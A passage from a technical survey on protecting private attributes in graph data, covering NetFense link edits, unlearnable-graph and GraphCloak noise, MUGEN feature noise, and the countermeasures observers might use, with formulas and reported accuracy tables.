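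Some observers need no profile statements from the target network. *Taipan* (Song and Palanisamy, 2026) trains a model on other graphs in which the attributes are visible, then adapts it to the target network using the model's own most confident predictions there. Such graphs come from public repositories, data brokers and leaks, including a LinkedIn breach that exposed about 165 million accounts. Song and Palanisamy report strong results even when these graphs differ from the target, although they consider only homophilous graphs. False or blank entries in the target network would not corrupt the labels this model learns from, and another observer could use its predictions to check whether to reverse those of a model trained on false entries.

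## Altering links to protect private data

A user who leaves an attribute off their profile may still reveal it through their links, because friends tend to have attributes in common. AttrOBF uses false profile entries to counter this and doesn't change the links. A platform or data publisher can instead change the links before anyone trains a model on them. NetFense does this to hide one label while keeping another predictable. An "unlearnable graph" contains link noise meant to make any model trained on it fail on unaltered data. Neither method needs the trainer's cooperation. *Information Obfuscation of Graph Neural Networks* (Liao, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that does, because it filters out a private attribute during training.

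### Hiding one label and keeping another

In *NetFense* (Hsieh and Li, 2021), every node has a private label with two values, such as gender, and a useful label, such as a topic of interest. The company that owns the data wants to keep an observer's GNN from reliably predicting the private label while still letting it predict the useful one correctly. NetFense aims for the GNN to have a confidence of 0.5 in each private value, because an observer could reverse predictions that were reliably wrong.

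The protector trains one GCN for each label on the clean graph and removes the nonlinear step, as Nettack's surrogate does. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be a node's scores for the two private values, and let $s_{\mathrm{useful}}$ be its score for the useful class that the model predicted on the clean graph. NetFense looks for links that minimise

$$\frac{|s_1-s_2|^{a_d}}{(s_{\mathrm{useful}})^{a_m}}.$$

The numerator is small when the model doesn't separate the private values, and the denominator is large when the useful prediction is secure. The exponents set the balance between the two, and Hsieh and Li use $a_d=2$ and $a_m=1$. The table compares three invented edits to one node's links.

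| Edit | $s_1-s_2$ | $s_{\mathrm{useful}}$ | Ratio with $a_m=1$ | Ratio with $a_m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.213 | 0.071 |
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| B | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.057 | 0.020 |
| C | −0.6 | 3.0 | 0.120 | 0.040 |

If $s_1$ belongs to the true value, Nettack would choose C, which makes the private prediction wrong by the widest margin. NetFense chooses A at the default setting, at a high cost to the useful label, and B when $a_m$ is 2. (The formula assumes that the useful score stays positive. An edit that made it negative would give a negative ratio and count as an excellent choice, so the code presumably prevents this.)

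A small gap between the scores protects private data only if some nodes end up on each side of the boundary. If every node ended up just on the true side, an observer who always picked the likelier value would be right every time, however low the model's confidence.

### How NetFense picks links

For each protected node, NetFense repeats these steps:

1. List the pairs that include the protected node and pass an unnoticeability test.
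2. For each pair, add the link if it is missing or remove it if it exists, and recalculate the ratio with the models' weights fixed.
3. Keep the change with the lowest ratio.
4. Stop when the budget runs out or no pair passes the test.

The test uses personalised PageRank, which follows a random walker who starts at one node, moves along links and returns to the start with probability $\alpha$ at each step. With $D$ for the diagonal matrix of node degrees, the matrix

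$$\Pi=\alpha\left(I-(1-\alpha)D^{-1}A\right)^{-1}$$

gives the probability of finding a walker from node $i$ at node $j$. Hsieh and Li estimate how much each possible edit would change these probabilities and exclude the most disruptive 10% of pairs. Stricter thresholds weakened the protection.

In a separate test, making the least disruptive edits first hardly changed the clustering of neighbours. Edits chosen by Nettack's degree test damaged it more. But NetFense takes the 90% of pairs that pass and chooses the edits that best hide the label, so this test doesn't show that NetFense's own edits are hard to notice.

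The budget is also large, at 20 edits for one protected node, while the average paper in Cora has four links. When Hsieh and Li protect many nodes, they allow ten edits per node. Protecting a tenth of Cora's test nodes could then take about 2,170 edits, equal to 40% of the graph's 5,429 links.

### Results on both labels

The experiments use Cora, Citeseer and PIT, a network of 851 nodes that describes relations between terrorists. None of these datasets has a private label, so Hsieh and Li treat one of the features as the private label. In the citation graphs, Cora and Citeseer, this feature is whether a paper contains a particular word.

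The table gives a GCN's accuracy on 40 protected nodes, averaged over up to five data splits. The Nettack column shows an attack on the private label alone.

| Graph | Label | Clean | Random edits | Nettack | NetFense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | useful | 96.0 | 85.5 | 69.0 | 91.5 |
| Cora | private | 68.5 | 60.5 | 2.0 | 54.0 |
| Citeseer | useful | 98.0 | 81.0 | 24.5 | 84.5 |
| Citeseer | private | 84.0 | 77.0 | 27.0 | 68.5 |
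| PIT | useful | 100.0 | 95.0 | 74.5 | 95.5 |
| PIT | private | 82.5 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.5 |

On Cora, NetFense works as intended. After Nettack, reversing the predictions of the private label gives 98% accuracy, far more than on the clean graph. On the other two graphs, the private label can still be predicted better than by chance after NetFense, if its values are about equally common. On Citeseer, accuracy on the useful label also falls by 13.5 points.

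Nodes with few links were harder to protect. Hsieh and Li divided PIT's nodes into four groups by number of links and measured the model's margin, which is the probability of the true private value minus the probability of the other value. The margin fell by 0.17 in the group with the fewest links and by about 0.5 in each of the other groups.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the model behind these results was trained on the altered graph. NetFense does not simulate retraining. As with Nettack, retraining should matter little when only one node is protected, but edits to protect thousands of users could shift the model's weights, as Metattack's edits do.

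### Who would make the edits, and who else they affect

Every edit changes one of the protected node's links, so users could in principle make the edits themselves, but choosing them requires data on the whole network, as it does for AttrOBF. The platform has that data, though Hsieh and Li acknowledge that it can't add or end friendships on users' behalf. They suggest that the platform show users how much a new link would reveal, or offer to hide the most revealing links automatically. Both measures only remove links, whereas NetFense also adds them, and the paper has no results for removal alone.

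The ratio is calculated for only one node, but each edit also changes the averages of the node at the other end. An edit that hides one user's attribute could therefore expose a neighbour's. However, accuracy in predicting the private label fell across all test nodes as NetFense protected more of them, so this was not the usual outcome.

NetFense's formula preserves only the ability to predict the useful label. Anyone who uses the published graph to count friendships, recommend contacts or find communities is working with false links and has no assurance that the result is accurate. Hiding the private label while keeping the useful one predictable is also harder when the two are closely related, and impossible when they are identical. In the main experiments, they were almost unrelated. When Hsieh and Li constructed a useful label that partly matched the private one, NetFense kept it predictable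 but hid the private label less well.

### Making training too easy

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Graph*, try to stop others from training a useful model at all. They study the classification of whole graphs, such as small social networks or molecules, instead of the nodes within one graph. The publisher changes links in the training graphs but leaves the labels correct, aiming to make any model trained on the altered graphs have a high loss on clean ones.

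Liu and colleagues replace this bilevel problem with an easier min-min problem:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\min_{\delta_i}\mathcal L\left(f_\theta(G_i\oplus\delta_i),\,y_i\right).$$

Here $G_i\oplus\delta_i$ is training graph $i$ after the link changes $\delta_i$, which must stay within the budget, and $y_i$ is its true label. The procedure alternates between the two minimisations:

1. Hold the surrogate's weights fixed and calculate the gradient of its training loss for every possible link.
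2. Add missing links with a negative gradient and delete existing links with a positive one, starting with the largest gradients. Each of these changes should lower the loss.
3. Update the weights on the altered graphs, which lowers the loss further.
4. Return to step 1.

An ordinary attacker does the opposite in step 2. Metattack's Meta-Train variant, for instance, picks links that make the labelled nodes harder to fit after training, while this method picks links that make the training graphs easier to fit. The easier fit does harm because the model relies on the added links and fails to learn genuine patterns. If a genuine pattern identifies the right class 80% of the time and the added links identify it every time, training will favour the added links, which are missing from clean graphs.

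The aim is to make a trained model fail on clean data, rather than to make anyone's attribute uncertain. But the min-min problem doesn't measure performance on clean data, so experiments have to test whether the model fails there.

### What the link noise achieved

*Unlearnable Graph* reports that changing at most 5% of the possible links reduced accuracy from 77.33% to 42.47% on COLLAB, a set of 5,000 small social networks in three classes. The same team's longer paper, *GraphCloak* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023), reports much weaker results. It limits changes to a tenth of each graph's existing links and adds two other methods. One alters node features by the same min-min principle. The other creates a shortcut without a surrogate by inserting a small random subgraph into every training graph, using a different subgraph for each class. The table gives accuracy on clean COLLAB graphs after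 training on altered ones.

| Model | No changes | Random link changes | Min-min links | Min-min features | Planted subgraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.7 | 79.2 | 77.5 | 66.9 | 61.6 |
| GAT | 83.4 | 78.4 | 78.7 | 67.1 | 51.1 |
| GIN | 73.8 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 61.8 | 47.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 77.8 | 65.7 | 63.0 | 30.1 | 52.2 |

GIN is a GNN that sums the representations of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them. Averaged over the four models, min-min links lowered accuracy by only one point more than random changes did. They took more than a day to compute for the GCN, while the planted subgraphs took about 15 minutes. The two papers may have used different budgets, but neither explains why the 42% result was not reproduced.

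The reversed goal wasn't always better than the usual one either. On COLLAB, link changes that raised the training loss did about three points less damage on average than the min-min links. But on MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, the loss-raising changes cut the GCN's accuracy to 34.2%, while the min-min links left it at 80.7%. Liu and colleagues also found that small amounts of noise sometimes improved accuracy on clean graphs, perhaps by making the training data more varied. They advise publishers to exceed a minimum budget but have no method for finding it.

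Only a publisher with access to the graphs and their labels could do this. A member of one network can't change the links between other members, let alone those in thousands of other networks. As with AttrOBF, withholding the labels would be simpler, unless they have to be public.

To test whether the noise also harms other uses of the data, Liu and colleagues took Tox21, in which each molecule has labels from 12 toxicity tests, and computed noise against one label. The min-min links lowered the GCN's accuracy on that label from 76.0% to 67.0%, and on a nearly uncorrelated label from 62.3% to 56.0%. Both labels were roughly balanced, so guessing gives about 50%. The noise therefore removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing on the targeted label and half of it on the other, though Liu and colleagues regard the second loss as small.

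### Unlearnable data for node classification

In a single social network, the observer usually wants to label nodes in the same graph that the protector altered, so there may be no clean graph on which the model can fail. Liu, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *MUGEN*, avoid this problem by altering only the features of the training nodes and keeping the links. They limit the noise in each feature to 20% of that feature's standard deviation.

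MUGEN also alternates between training a model and improving the noise, but mainly minimises a different quantity. For each pair of classes $c$ and $c'$, it calculates

$$\frac{s_c+s_{c'}}{\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average representation in class $c$ and $s_c$ is the average distance from it. A low value means tight, well-separated classes, which give the model an easy shortcut. The method can combine this with the ordinary training loss, and can apply it to node labels, graph labels and missing links at once.

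On PubMed, the noise lowered a GCN's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.90 to 0.66. On Cora, the score fell only from 0.86 to 0.81. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect on either graph.

*MUGEN* also compares feature noise with GraphCloak's link noise, though only for whole-graph classification. On the ENZYMES dataset, when the protector and observer used the same type of model, feature noise lowered accuracy by 23 to 43 points and link noise lowered it by zero to 18. Hsieh and Li found the opposite for NetFense, where link changes hid the private label and feature changes did not. The two findings are compatible because NetFense changes one node's surroundings while the model's weights stay fixed, whereas MUGEN slightly shifts many training nodes to distort the weights.

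This kind of protection isn't designed to preserve other uses of the data. MUGEN is meant to degrade performance on several tasks because the publisher can't predict which one an observer will choose, and legitimate users receive the same altered data. Liu, Zhao and Liu advise publishers to test the altered data on the tasks they want to support before releasing it.

### Cleaning the graph

Hsieh and Li tested NetFense against one stronger observer, who used RGCN, a model that represents nodes as probability distributions to reduce the effect of false links. RGCN was even less confident about the private label than the ordinary GCN. But this observer didn't know about the changes to the graph and didn't try to repair it. A filter that deletes links between dissimilar nodes might remove some of the links that NetFense added, though it couldn't restore the ones that NetFense deleted.

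*GraphCloak* reports results for two countermeasures. The first, adversarial training, raised GIN's accuracy on MUTAG from 74.6% to 81.6% with min-min links and from 36.0% to 65.8% with planted subgraphs. It made the other two models less accurate in most cases, but the training method itself may have been the cause, since it also reduced GraphSAGE's accuracy on unaltered data from 79.8% to 34.2%. The second countermeasure gives less weight to neighbours with unusual features. With min-min links on PROTEINS, another set of graphs, it reached 57.5% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for an ordinary GCN.

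In tests of MUGEN on PROTEINS, none of the defenses tried (hiding random features, dropping random links and adversarial training) restored the original performance. The noise may be easier to remove from Cora. Cora's original features are zeros and ones, whose standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the noise can be at most 0.1, and rounding each value to 0 or 1 would remove it completely. If the publisher had first rescaled each paper's features, as is common, an observer could probably still separate the tiny false values from the real ones.

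Random noise with a formal guarantee doesn't have this weakness. Edge differential privacy limits how much any single link can affect what the publisher releases, and no later processing of the release can weaken that limit. *EdgeRefine* (2026) adds such noise while trying to keep the graph useful, and tests this method against an attack that infers links. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) tests six edge-privacy methods against an observer who reconstructs the overall structure of a private graph by querying a GNN, and proposes its own defence. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a less formal defence for models that generate graphs, flipping the least important links to preserve quality. These methods protect information about the graphs themselves, but a user's private attribute can remain predictable from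 many links together, even if no single link is certain.

### Observers with an older copy

An observer who saved the graph before the protector changed it doesn't need to remove the changes. They can train a model on the old copy and use it to infer attributes such as gender or home town, which rarely change. Comparing the two copies would also reveal the altered links, mixed with real changes such as new friendships. NetFense can't help users whose links someone has already saved, except by obscuring what they do later.

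*GraphCloak* excludes this case by assuming that the observer trains on exactly the graphs the publisher altered. Its closest test leaves some of the training graphs clean, as if the observer had old copies of only those. Accuracy on clean data then rose sharply for both min-min methods, but the planted subgraphs remained more effective. With subgraphs in 80% of the training graphs from IMDB-BINARY, a set of 1,000 social networks, the GCN's accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 61.8% when every graph had one and 78.3% when none did. An observer who knew which graphs were clean could do better by discarding the rest.
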